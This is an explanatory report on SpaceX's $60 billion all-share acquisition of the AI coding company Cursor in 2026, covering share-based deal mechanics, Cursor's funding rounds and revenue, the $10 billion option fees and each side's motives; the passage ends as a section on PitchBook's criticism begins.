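# SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor: its financing, its rank among technology acquisitions and what the price implied

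## The two companies and how a purchase with shares works

SpaceX, the rocket, satellite and AI company that Elon Musk runs, completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*. They had signed the binding agreement on 16 June. The agreed price was $60 billion, which SpaceX paid in its own newly issued shares. Anysphere is the San Francisco company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor, and nearly everyone, including the company itself, uses "Cursor" for both the company and the product.

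### What Cursor does

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and editing code. It came out in 2023 as a modified copy of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, with added AI features. At first, it mostly suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. Later versions added agents, AI models that carry out a job over many steps. A programmer can ask in ordinary English for, say, a password-reset page, and the agent searches the project for the relevant code, edits the files and runs commands to check that the result works. Since October 2025, users have been able to run several agents at once.

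Four classmates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, started the company in 2022 (Fortune, 2026). Truell, the chief executive, was 25 at the time of the deal, and Lunnemark left in October 2025. The National (2026) listed Nvidia, Samsung, Stripe and OpenAI among the companies that routinely use the tool. Some of the public evidence about usage is marketing, though. Cursor's website quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that all of his roughly 40,000 engineers now have AI help, which does not necessarily mean that they all use Cursor.

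The models that write code in Cursor come largely from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cursor also trains its own models, but it built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made freely downloadable. Cursor is therefore an AI application company, meaning that it sells a product built largely on AI models, often ones that others trained. Such a company can lose access to models if its suppliers withdraw them. Two weeks after the closing, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop providing models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI's models were still available in Cursor in early December, and no new end date had been announced.

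SpaceX renamed the Cursor product Grok Build on 30 November 2026, after Grok, its own family of AI models. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model files and tools and carries out the steps it chooses.

### What SpaceX had become by 2026

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and became known for its reusable rockets. By the time it bought Cursor, launches made up less than half of its sales. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing in June, divides the company into three segments. The 2025 figures below are in millions of dollars.

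| Segment | Main products | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Rocket launches, crew and cargo flights | 4,086 | −657 | 3,832 |
| Connectivity | Starlink satellite internet | 11,387 | 4,423 | 4,178 |
| AI | Grok, the social network X, computing power | 3,201 | −6,355 | 12,727 |
| Total | | 18,674 | −2,589 | 20,737 |

SpaceX made its profit from Starlink and spent it on AI. The AI segment brought in about 17% of revenue but accounted for about 61% of capital spending, a share that rose to roughly three quarters in the first three months of 2026.

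SpaceX acquired its AI business on 2 February 2026 by merging with xAI, the AI company that Musk had founded in 2023. xAI had taken over X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, so SpaceX's AI segment includes the social network. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, and accounting rules treat a merger between companies under common control as a rearrangement of what the same owner already had. SpaceX therefore restated its past accounts as if xAI had always belonged to it, and the AI row in the table covers a year in which SpaceX did not yet own any of that business. Cursor, however, belonged to outsiders, so its sales count as SpaceX's only from the day of closing.

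SpaceX's AI unit was called SpaceXAI when the deal closed. It had officially changed its name from xAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) noted in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Musk said in October that he would rename it SpaceXSI to match President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

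This unit also sells computing power to competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in May to pay close to $45 billion for computing, or about $15 billion a year, and Google made a similar arrangement, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. SpaceX's total revenue rose 91.9% from a year earlier to $7.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) identified AI as the company's fastest-growing business.

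SpaceXAI was much weaker at selling its own models to companies. Grok had lagged behind its rivals, especially at writing code, and few businesses had adopted it. Cursor did have customers, and WTOP (2026) identified its reach among professional software engineers, which SpaceX had advertised, as a likely part of the attraction. Cursor wanted chips to train better and cheaper models.

### Paying with new shares

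A company can make a $60 billion purchase without spending $60 billion in cash by creating new shares of its own stock and giving them to the owners of the company it buys. Suppose a buyer has 100 shares trading at $10 each, so the stock market values it at $1,000, and it agrees to buy a smaller company for $250. It could use money from its bank account or borrow it. It could also create 25 new shares, worth $250 at the market price, and give them to the smaller company's owners in exchange for theirs. The buyer would then own the smaller company without having spent any cash, and it would have 125 shares instead of 100.

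The buyer's existing shareholders pay for the purchase by giving up part of their ownership. Someone with 10 shares used to own 10% of the buyer and now owns 8% of the enlarged company, a reduction called dilution. Dilution costs shareholders money if the purchase disappoints. Suppose the buyer on its own makes a profit of $100 a year, of which this shareholder's part was $10. After the deal, that part is 8% of the two businesses' combined profit, so the smaller company has to add $25 a year of profit to bring it back up to $10.

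Dilution alone does not make anyone poorer. If the smaller company is worth $250, the combined company is worth $1,250, and each of the 125 shares is still worth $10. If it is worth only $150, the combined company is worth $1,150 and each share $9.20. The old shareholders lose $80 in total, which the sellers gain. If the buyer had paid the same price in cash, the old shareholders would have lost the full $100 overpayment. With shares, the sellers own a fifth of the combined company, so they bear a fifth of the overpayment. If the purchase is a bargain, the old shareholders likewise give up a fifth of the gain.

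The buyer's own shares may also be mispriced. If they are overpriced and the sellers accept them at the market price, the buyer's existing shareholders gain at the sellers' expense. Suppose the buyer's shares trade at $10 but its business justifies only $5. The combined company is then worth $500 plus $250, or $6 for each of the 100 existing and 25 new shares. The sellers gave up a company worth $250 for shares worth $150, and the existing shareholders are better off by the $100 difference.

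Both effects apply to SpaceX. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a note on the June announcement, described the stock as significantly overvalued but the purchase as "more or less value-neutral." It forecast a sizable dilution, offset by better revenue from business customers, and lowered its estimate of a SpaceX share's fair value only from $63 to $62. Because the forecast depends on customers SpaceX had yet to win, it is weak evidence about whether the price was right.

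SpaceX has two main classes of stock. Class A shares, which the sellers received, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, mostly through Class B stock. The purchase diluted every existing shareholder's claim on SpaceX's profits, including Musk's, but he kept control of the company.

The exchange of shares was legally a merger. A SpaceX subsidiary named X67 Inc. merged into Anysphere, which survived as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and Anysphere's shares became SpaceX shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* set out the terms in June. Lawyers like this form partly because the target remains the same legal person and generally keeps its contracts. However, the other party can still leave if its contract allows that when the owner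 changes, and OpenAI used such a clause in its agreement with Cursor.

### When the buyer's share price moves before closing

In the example, the buyer issued its 25 shares immediately. Real deals take weeks or months to close, and the buyer's share price changes in the meantime, so the agreement has to specify what stays fixed. In a fixed-value deal, the two sides agree on an amount of money, and the number of shares depends on the buyer's share price at closing. In a fixed-ratio deal, they agree on how many of the buyer's shares to exchange for each of the target's, and the value of the payment rises and falls with the buyer's share price.

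Here is the same $250 purchase under both arrangements, with three possible share prices at closing.

| Buyer's share price at closing | Fixed value: new shares | Fixed value: sellers' stake | Fixed ratio: new shares | Fixed ratio: value to sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 20 | 16.7% | 25 | $312.50 |
| $10.00 | 25 | 20.0% | 25 | $250.00 |
| $5.00 | 50 | 33.3% | 25 | $125.00 |

If the buyer's share price halves before closing under a fixed ratio, the sellers receive half of what they expected, and the buyer's existing shareholders are not diluted any further. Under a fixed value, the sellers still get their $250, but the buyer has to issue twice as many shares, so its existing shareholders face more dilution as well as the fall in the share price. If the price rises instead, the buyer issues fewer shares and they are diluted less. The fixed value protects the sellers only until closing.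 After that they own the buyer's stock and lose money if it falls, like any other shareholder.

SpaceX and Cursor fixed the value of the payment at $60 billion and left the number of shares open until August. The agreement converted dollars into shares using SpaceX's volume-weighted average price over the seven trading days before closing. This kind of average gives more weight to prices at which more shares changed hands. If 900 shares trade at $10 and 100 trade at $20, the simple average is $15, but the volume-weighted average is $11. Averaging over several days also limits the effect of one unusual afternoon of trading on how much of SpaceX the sellers receive.

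### What the $60 billion measures

The $60 billion is an equity value, which is the value of all the ownership claims on a company, including its cash. Enterprise value is the price of the business itself, calculated by adding the company's debt to its equity value and subtracting its cash. Suppose the $250 company in the example has $60 in the bank and owes $10. The buyer gives $250 in shares, takes on the $10 debt and gets the $60, so the business costs it $200. Because it pays in shares, the buyer can end up with more cash than it had before. If Cursor had more cash than debt, SpaceX paid less than $60 billion for the business itself.

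The usual way to compare prices across fast-growing companies is the revenue multiple, a company's value divided by its yearly revenue. Both value and revenue can be measured in more than one way. Yearly revenue can mean sales over the past twelve months, but for a young software company it more often means annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Suppose the smaller company sold $2, $2.50, $3 and $5 in its last four quarters. Its sales for the year were $12.50, but its annualized revenue, based on the last quarter, is $20. Dividing the equity value of $250 by these figures gives multiples of 20 and 12.5, while dividing the enterprise value of $200 gives 16 and 10. The multiple for the same deal can therefore be twice as high with one choice of figures as with another.

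Annualizing is useful when sales are growing fast. If they double within a year, revenue from the past twelve months understates the company's current sales. But the method assumes that revenue will stay at the level of the latest month or quarter, and customers who pay monthly can cancel at short notice. Annualized revenue is also not an audited figure for a completed year, and companies differ in what they include in it.

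The Next Web reported in June that Cursor had about $2.6 billion in annualized business revenue, a figure the company had shared with Reuters. The $60 billion equity value is about 23 times that figure. If "business revenue" excludes individual programmers who pay for their own subscriptions, Cursor's total revenue was higher and the multiple was lower.

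## 2022 to April 2026: how investors priced Cursor before SpaceX

Between 2023 and 2025, Cursor sold new shares to outside investors in five funding rounds. The share price in each round implies a value for the whole company. For example, an investor who pays $1 million for 1% values the company at $100 million. The last completed round, in November 2025, valued Cursor at $29.3 billion, a little under half of what SpaceX agreed to pay seven months later.

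Cursor's founders first wanted to build AI autocomplete for the software mechanical engineers use to design parts, according to Contrary Research. They had little training data and no expertise, and they found the market stagnant, so by mid-2022 they had switched to tools for programmers. OpenAI's startup fund invested $8 million in September 2023, Analytics India Magazine reported, making OpenAI one of Cursor's first backers as well as a supplier of its models.

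### Five rounds and a sixth under negotiation

A valuation can exclude the money raised in a round (pre-money) or include it (post-money). If investors put $2 million into a company worth $8 million pre-money, it is worth $10 million post-money and they own 20% of it. Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation is post-money, according to its law firm, Goodwin (2025), while the April 2026 figure is pre-money.

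| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Annualized revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, September 2023 | $8 million | Not public | OpenAI Startup Fund | Not public | Unknown |
| Series A, August 2024 | $60 million | $400 million | Andreessen Horowitz | About $19 million | About 21 |
| Series B, January 2025 | $105 million | $2.5 billion | Thrive Capital | About $100 million | About 25 |
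| Series C, June 2025 | $900 million | $9.9 billion | Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Accel | Over $500 million | Just under 20 |
| Series D, November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | Accel, Coatue | Over $1 billion | Up to 29 |
| Talks, April 2026 | About $2 billion | Over $50 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (co-lead) | About $2 billion | About 25 |

Cursor's completed funding rounds add up to about $3.37 billion, close to the $3.38 billion total in eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*. For the Series C, newspapers reported a valuation of $9 billion in May 2025, and Cursor announced one of $9.9 billion in June. The difference equals the $900 million raised, so the newspapers were probably reporting the pre-money valuation.

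The multiples are approximate because investors agree on a price weeks or months before a company announces it. The clearest case is the Series B. In December 2024, SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024) relayed the first reports of the round and put October's annualized revenue at $48 million. McKay's *Anysphere Raises $105M for AI Coding Assistant Cursor, Reaching $2.5B Valuation* put it at $100 million by the January announcement. The $2.5 billion valuation was about 52 times the October figure and 25 times the January one.

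Even so, the multiple stayed between roughly 20 and 29 while revenue grew about a hundredfold, so nearly all of the rise in Cursor's valuation came from higher sales. But revenue growth was slowing. The rounds from August 2024 onward came about five months apart, as did the April 2026 talks. Annualized revenue grew about fivefold between the Series A and the Series B and fivefold again before the Series C, but it only doubled before the Series D and doubled again by April 2026. Doubling in five months is still extremely fast, but investors were paying at least as much for each dollar of revenue as they had when it was growing fivefold.

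Higher valuations also let Cursor raise more money while giving up less of the company. It sold about 15% for $60 million in the Series A, if that valuation was post-money, and about 8% for $2.3 billion in the Series D. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that each of the four founders still held 4.5% after all the rounds. Each stake was worth about $1.3 billion at the Series D price and $2.7 billion at SpaceX's.

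Google, which supplied Cursor with models, and Nvidia, a large customer, both invested in the Series D. Such investors may have reasons besides the expected return to buy shares. But they did not lead the later rounds. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025) named the investment firms Accel and Coatue as co-leads of the Series D, and the lead investor normally negotiates the price.

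### Revenue from $100 million to $2 billion

Cursor had almost no revenue at the start of 2024. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, put Cursor's annualized revenue at $65 million that November in *Cursor at $65M ARR*, and at $100 million at the end of the year in *Cursor at $100M ARR*. Sacra estimated that only about 1.3% of the world's developers used the editor at that point, compared with 28% for Visual Studio Code. Investors could therefore expect many more customers even if the number of programmers did not grow.

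Cursor's annualized revenue reached $200 million in March 2025, according to Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack*, and the company announced in June that it had passed $500 million. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* reported that OpenAI considered buying Cursor around this time, but that it was not for sale. Its revenue was then doubling about every two months. By the Series D in November, annualized revenue was over $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's valuation has almost tripled in the last five months*. In early 2026 it was about $2 billion, the figure Granda (2026) used in April in *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note for the data company PitchBook.

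### $2.6 billion or $4 billion in mid-2026

Two very different figures for Cursor's annualized revenue were circulating when SpaceX signed the purchase agreement in June. Reuters had seen company data showing about $2.6 billion, while Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimated about $4 billion for May. Much of the gap arises because Sacra estimated total revenue, while the Reuters story, as carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), described the $2.6 billion as business-to-business revenue, which excludes programmers who pay for their own subscriptions. Some later accounts, including IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), gave $2.6 billion as Cursor's annualized revenue without that qualification.

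The two figures are roughly consistent. Large organizations provided about 60% of Cursor's revenue in April, according to The Next Web (2026). If business customers still provided 60% in June, their $2.6 billion would imply a total of about $4.3 billion. If the $2.6 billion also included small teams that Cursor did not count as enterprise customers, the business share would be higher and the implied total lower. A 75% share, for example, would imply a total of about $3.5 billion.

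Sacra's estimate requires total revenue to have doubled within a few months, from about $2 billion early in the year, but Cursor's own data suggest similar growth. If businesses supplied 60% of that $2 billion, or $1.2 billion, business revenue would also have roughly doubled by June. ABI Research also gave $4 billion but cited no source, so it may have repeated Sacra's estimate. A total near $4 billion is plausible, and $2.6 billion is better read as a minimum. With revenue of $4 billion, SpaceX's price was 15 times revenue instead of 23.

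### What the revenue cost

Revenue multiples don't reflect what a company spends to earn its revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. Established software companies often keep 70% or more, because serving another customer costs them little. Cursor had to pay another company whenever a request went to that company's model. Model suppliers generally charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and an agent may call the model dozens of times for one task. If a programmer pays $20 a month and uses $25 worth of models, the gross margin on that customer is minus 25%, and heavier use lowers it further.

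Cursor's gross margin was negative until it turned slightly positive shortly before April 2026, according to TechCrunch reporting summarized in Developments Today's *Cursor's reported fundraising points to a new phase*. Cursor made a gross profit on large corporate accounts but still lost money on individual programmers, who had driven its early growth. The investors who paid up to 29 times revenue in November 2025 were therefore buying revenue that yielded no gross profit. Their price made sense only if they expected the cost of models to fall or customers to accept higher prices.

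Neither Cursor nor its suppliers have published what it paid for models. But its gross margin was near zero, so when its annualized revenue passed $1 billion, its direct costs must have been about $1 billion a year, and outside models were probably the largest part. The data site Amplifying repeats a hard-to-believe report that Cursor at one point provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion that August, when Cursor's was about a tenth as large. To provide 40%, Cursor would have had to spend around four times its own revenue on Anthropic's models alone, and it could not have done that for long and still had the cash it later held.

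### Suppliers that became competitors

In its early years, Cursor used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for reasoning and writing code, and trained its own small models for jobs that had to be nearly instant, such as predicting the programmer's next edit. This arrangement suited all three companies until Anthropic and OpenAI released their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Sacra argued that they wanted Cursor's position between the programmer and the model, because whoever supplies the tool collects the subscription fees and the usage data.

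A supplier that competes with its own customer has a cost advantage. Suppose Anthropic spends $6 running a model for a job and charges Cursor $10. Cursor must charge its customer more than $10 to make a gross profit, while Anthropic can sell the same work through Claude Code for $8 and still earn $2. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Amplifying. That put it ahead of Cursor about a year after Claude Code launched.

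Cursor let users choose among models from several companies and switch when a better one appeared, which its suppliers could not easily copy. Granda considered this Cursor's strongest protection against competitors. But offering a choice of models did not lower their cost. To cut that cost, Cursor needed its own model that was good enough for programmers to use for most of their work.

### Composer and the shortage of computing power

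Cursor released that model, Composer, in the autumn of 2025. Sacra describes it as four times faster than models of similar ability. Cursor first improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Version 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the original. For Composer 2, Cursor added continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on large amounts of text and code. Starting from Moonshot AI's model spared Cursor the expense of training a large one from scratch.

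Composer improved Cursor's finances quickly. The Next Web credited Cursor's slight gross profit in April 2026 to Composer and to cheaper outside models. When Cursor runs its own model, it pays for chips and electricity but not for a supplier's profit. Composer also gave Cursor a use for the data its editor had been collecting on what programmers ask for and how they revise the result.

Amplifying attributes Cursor's push for in-house models to the rise of Claude Code and dates the push to January 2026. Cursor was already selling Composer by then, so competition from Claude Code can at most have sped up an existing plan. Amplifying also reports that Cursor described Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as more than 85% its own work, though it is unclear what the percentage measures.

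Cursor needed far more chips than it had to train a model that could match the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it was competing for them with companies that spent tens of billions of dollars a year on chips. The American Bazaar wrote that severe shortages of computing power had constrained Cursor's growth, and Granda read the SpaceX partnership as a bet that computing power was the constraint on the product.

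### The balance sheet and the last round

Cursor had enough money for its ordinary business. On 31 January 2026, the end of its fiscal year, Anysphere had $3.1 billion in total assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and about $550 million in liabilities, according to figures from SpaceX's prospectus reported in *SpaceX's IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026). The cash equaled about 80% of all the money Cursor had raised from investors.

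Subtracting Cursor's $2.7 billion of cash from the $60 billion purchase price gives a first estimate of enterprise value of $57.3 billion, or just under $57.9 billion if all the liabilities were debt. Cursor's cash may have changed a lot between January and the August closing, but it was too small relative to the price to alter the multiples much.

Cursor's $2.7 billion in cash was small relative to the cost of training large models. Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month for capacity that includes about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an earlier draft of the prospectus. Cursor's cash would have paid for about two months of the same capacity.

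In April 2026, Cursor was negotiating to raise $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, about 70% above its Series D valuation. Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reported on 17 April that the talks were advanced, that Andreessen Horowitz would co-lead the round and that Nvidia planned to take part. Cursor would have sold just under 4% of itself and, based on the January figures, would have had about $4.7 billion in cash afterwards, enough to pay for less than four months of Anthropic's capacity. On 21 April, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

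## April 2026: the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion

SpaceX and Cursor signed two contracts on 19 April 2026. One supplied Cursor with computing power, and the other gave SpaceX a call option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy the company at a price fixed in advance. SpaceX announced the arrangement on X on 21 April. The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* says the post preceded a New York Times report that treated the purchase as complete. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called the arrangement a partnership to "scale up Composer", Cursor's own coding model.

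Cursor was on course to close its $2 billion funding round that week until a few hours before the post, according to a person quoted in AI News' *How SpaceX preempted a $2B fundraise with a $60B buyout offer* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch story. But Cursor had signed the option two days before the post, so either it was keeping the round open as a fallback or the person did not know about the contract.

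SpaceX's prospectus showed that it would owe the $10 billion only if it gave up the purchase or seriously broke the contract, and not if it bought Cursor. The first reports had given only the outline. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) described a choice between buying Cursor by the end of the year and paying $10 billion for the collaboration. Fortune (2026) reversed this, calling the "actual deal" a $10 billion collaboration, with a purchase to follow if all went well.

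### What each side agreed to

Under the compute agreement, SpaceX gave Cursor capacity on its clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. In exchange, Cursor contributed staff, data, prompts, code and technical know-how. The two companies would work together on SpaceX's existing models, including Grok, and might develop new ones. SpaceX disclosed these terms in the amended prospectus of 3 June, but not the amount of computing power or its price.

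Each company kept its existing technology. They would jointly own any model they developed together, and each could sell it without sharing the proceeds. The collaboration could therefore have been useful to both companies without a merger. If SpaceX had decided not to buy Cursor, both could still have sold a model trained on SpaceX's machines, in competition with each other.

SpaceX described most of the compute agreement's terms in the prospectus, two weeks before the merger filing in June. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* still treated the agreement as a mystery, because the merger filing mentioned it without giving its terms.

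The option agreement was one-sided. SpaceX could exercise the option at its sole discretion, subject to its board's approval, and Cursor could not refuse. Cursor also accepted exclusivity obligations, which normally restrict a company from negotiating a sale to anyone else. It could end the agreement only if SpaceX committed a material breach and failed to fix it. Cursor's shareholders had thus capped their price, since SpaceX could still have bought the company for $60 billion if it had been worth $80 billion by the summer.

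### The $10 billion in fees

The $10 billion had two parts: the option contract set a termination fee of $1.5 billion, and the contract for computing power set a much larger "deferred services fee" of $8.5 billion. SpaceX would have to pay both if it terminated the option agreement, or if Cursor terminated it over a material breach by SpaceX. The prospectus does not specify what would happen if SpaceX let the option lapse, but its summary describes the choice as buying Cursor or paying a fee.

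News reports often called the whole $10 billion, a sixth of the purchase price, a breakup fee, and Granda, the PitchBook analyst, called it the largest in history. Only $1.5 billion of it, or 2.5% of the purchase price, was formally a termination fee. The name of the other fee, for $8.5 billion, suggests payment for Cursor's contribution to the joint work, postponed until the companies knew whether they would merge. The labels made no difference to SpaceX's decision, since the same events triggered both fees.

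SpaceX would owe the fees in cash, or in Class A shares if they fell due before its stock market listing. SpaceX and xAI together had about $24.8 billion in cash at the end of 2025, according to Reuters, so paying $10 billion in cash would have used up 40% of it. Under these terms, SpaceX would not have to make such a payment until it had raised new money from the public.

The $10 billion was five times what Cursor had been trying to raise and about three times everything it had raised since its founding, and Cursor would not have had to sell any shares to get it. But the money would have gone to the company rather than directly to its shareholders, who would have been left owning a business that its intended buyer had examined closely and turned down.

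### Buying or walking away

Once SpaceX was listed, not buying Cursor would cost it $10 billion in cash. Buying would cost $60 billion in new shares and almost no cash, and SpaceX would get whatever cash Cursor held, which was $2.7 billion in January. Buying would therefore cost $50 billion more than not buying.

The table shows how this changed the decision. The first column is the value SpaceX would get from owning Cursor, beyond what it would keep from the collaboration. The figures use the market price of SpaceX's shares and exclude the small part of any gain or loss that would go to Cursor's sellers as new SpaceX shareholders.

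| Value of owning Cursor | Result of buying | Result of walking away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | −$20 billion | −$10 billion | Walk away |
| $50 billion | −$10 billion | −$10 billion | No difference |
| $55 billion | −$5 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |
| $70 billion | +$10 billion | −$10 billion | Buy |

SpaceX could justify exercising the option in June if it believed that Cursor was worth more than $50 billion, roughly the valuation that investors had been ready to accept in April. If Cursor was worth $55 billion, for example, SpaceX would overpay by $5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion it would owe if it did not buy. In April, SpaceX had not yet promised any fees, so it could have avoided both the $60 billion and the $10 billion by not signing.

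The threshold falls further for anyone who thinks SpaceX's shares were overpriced, because $60 billion of overpriced shares costs existing shareholders less than $60 billion, while a $10 billion cash fee costs them the full amount. Before the June signing, Morningstar estimated a share's fair value at $63, against an offer price of $135 in the listing. At that ratio, $60 billion of stock was worth about $28 billion, and buying Cursor was the better choice if it was worth more than about $18 billion. SpaceX's directors presumably did not share Morningstar's low estimate, but any overpricing would lower the threshold and make a cash fee especially unattractive compared with paying in stock.

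On 19 May, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX intended to go ahead with the purchase. In June, Tully's *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing* (2026) called the purchase "highly likely" because SpaceX would otherwise have to pay $10 billion, and estimated that it would dilute SpaceX's shareholders by around 3.5%.

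The purchase was still not certain. SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that it had done only preliminary due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a company's finances, contracts and technology, and that it could not predict whether it would exercise the option. The merger also needed regulatory approval. If SpaceX's directors valued its shares at the market price, Cursor had to be worth at least $50 billion to justify buying it. A fall of a fifth in the value of AI companies between April and June, or the loss of an important model supplier, could have pushed Cursor below that threshold and made it cheaper to pay the $10 billion and leave.

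### What SpaceX wanted from Cursor

Musk had acknowledged that Grok "is currently behind in coding", according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts*, and SpaceX had already hired former Cursor engineering leads. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) presented the deal as part of an effort to catch up with rivals. SpaceX gave a more positive account in its prospectus, saying it wanted to own every layer of the business, from the computers through the models to the applications customers use, and that Cursor would supply the application.

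SpaceX's most specific reason for the deal was Cursor's data, which it expected to improve Grok. Programming produces unusually good material for training AI models because a computer can check much of the result by running tests. A model can therefore practice on thousands of tasks without a person grading each attempt. Cursor could also see what programmers ask a model for, how they revise an unsatisfactory answer and how they decide to structure a large program. A company that sells only a model sees much less of this.

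Distribution was another reason for the deal. Businesses had been slow to adopt Grok, but professional programmers already had Cursor open for much of the working day. SpaceX could offer them its models in Cursor instead of persuading them to try a new product.

SpaceX also expected coding to create steady demand for its computers. AI companies need chips both to train models and to run them to answer requests, which is called inference. Coding agents require a lot of inference because they call the model so often. This reason became somewhat weaker in May, when Anthropic agreed to rent a large part of SpaceX's computing capacity. SpaceX then had a paying customer for its chips, and it could not rent out any that it gave to Cursor. It maintained that it had enough for both Anthropic and Cursor.

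SpaceX could get much of this without a $60 billion purchase, because the compute agreement already gave it access to Cursor's data and staff and a share in any joint model. The purchase added lasting control. SpaceX could decide which models Cursor promoted, keep Cursor's engineers, collect its revenue and prevent a competitor from buying it.

SpaceX said little about Cursor's revenue in its prospectus. It told prospective shareholders that Cursor had "historically earned some revenue" from customers and that future revenue might differ significantly, an odd description of a business with billions of dollars in annualized sales. Companies have legal reasons to be cautious in a prospectus, but SpaceX wrote at length about data and distribution in the same passages. It also expected to record most of the price as goodwill, the amount paid above the fair value of identifiable assets minus liabilities.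 Cursor's assets exceeded its liabilities by only about $2.55 billion in January.

### What Cursor wanted from SpaceX

The only reason Cursor gave for the deal in its April announcement was that it had wanted to train larger models but had "been bottlenecked by compute". It cited the successive versions of Composer as evidence that more computing power had produced better models each time. SpaceX could offer about one gigawatt of computing power from Colossus and Colossus II, its data centers in and around Memphis.

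The funding round would not have solved this problem, because $2 billion would have paid for less than two months of the capacity Anthropic rented from SpaceX. The compute agreement gave Cursor immediate access to large clusters, and by mid-June the companies were jointly training Composer on Colossus, as IDC noted.

When the purchase closed in August, Cursor gave lower costs as another reason for the deal. It expected to use SpaceX's chips to build models that were stronger and cheaper to run, and to pass some of the saving on to customers. Lower running costs mattered because Cursor's gross margin had been barely above zero in April.

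Cursor wanted the compute agreement for the computing power. It most likely also granted an option on the whole company because SpaceX would not have offered the agreement without one. The $60 billion price was also attractive to Cursor's shareholders, at about twice the November valuation and up to 20% more than the valuation in the abandoned round.

### Why SpaceX waited for its listing

The option agreement linked SpaceX's deadline to its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX could exercise the option during a 30-day period starting seven trading days after the IPO was complete or on 30 September, whichever came first. Even if the IPO had been delayed until the following year, SpaceX would have had to decide by the end of October.

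SpaceX did not explain this timing in the prospectus. TechCrunch reported two reasons, according to an April summary by AIChief, a website about AI products: SpaceX wanted to avoid updating the confidential financial filings it had prepared for the IPO, and publicly traded stock would make it easier to pay for a $60 billion purchase.

Both reasons are plausible. US securities rules can require a company that is going public to include audited accounts for a large business it has just bought or will probably buy, and preparing them could have delayed the listing. As for the stock, a listed company can use the market price to value its shares, while a private company has to negotiate their value with the target. Sellers also generally prefer shares they can eventually sell on an exchange, although the shares in this deal would come with legal restrictions on resale.

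SpaceX may have had two further motives for waiting, both inferred from the terms. First, a successful listing would raise its share price, so it would have to issue fewer shares to pay the $60 billion. Granda made a related point in June, when he told Fortune (2026) that the IPO had given SpaceX "a premium currency". Second, waiting gave SpaceX about two months to work with Cursor and observe its engineers and models closely before deciding whether to buy it.

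SpaceX didn't use the full waiting period. Its shares began trading on 12 June, so the 30 days should have started in the last week of June, and Bloomberg's sources had expected a purchase in July. But SpaceX announced on 16 June that it had exercised the option. Kirkland & Ellis, Cursor's law firm, confirms the date in its press release *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). The two companies presumably agreed to the earlier date.

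### PitchBook's case against the deal

Granda published the most detailed early criticism in a note for PitchBook two days after the announcement. He thought Cursor was the clear winner and that the deal should worry anyone considering SpaceX's IPO.

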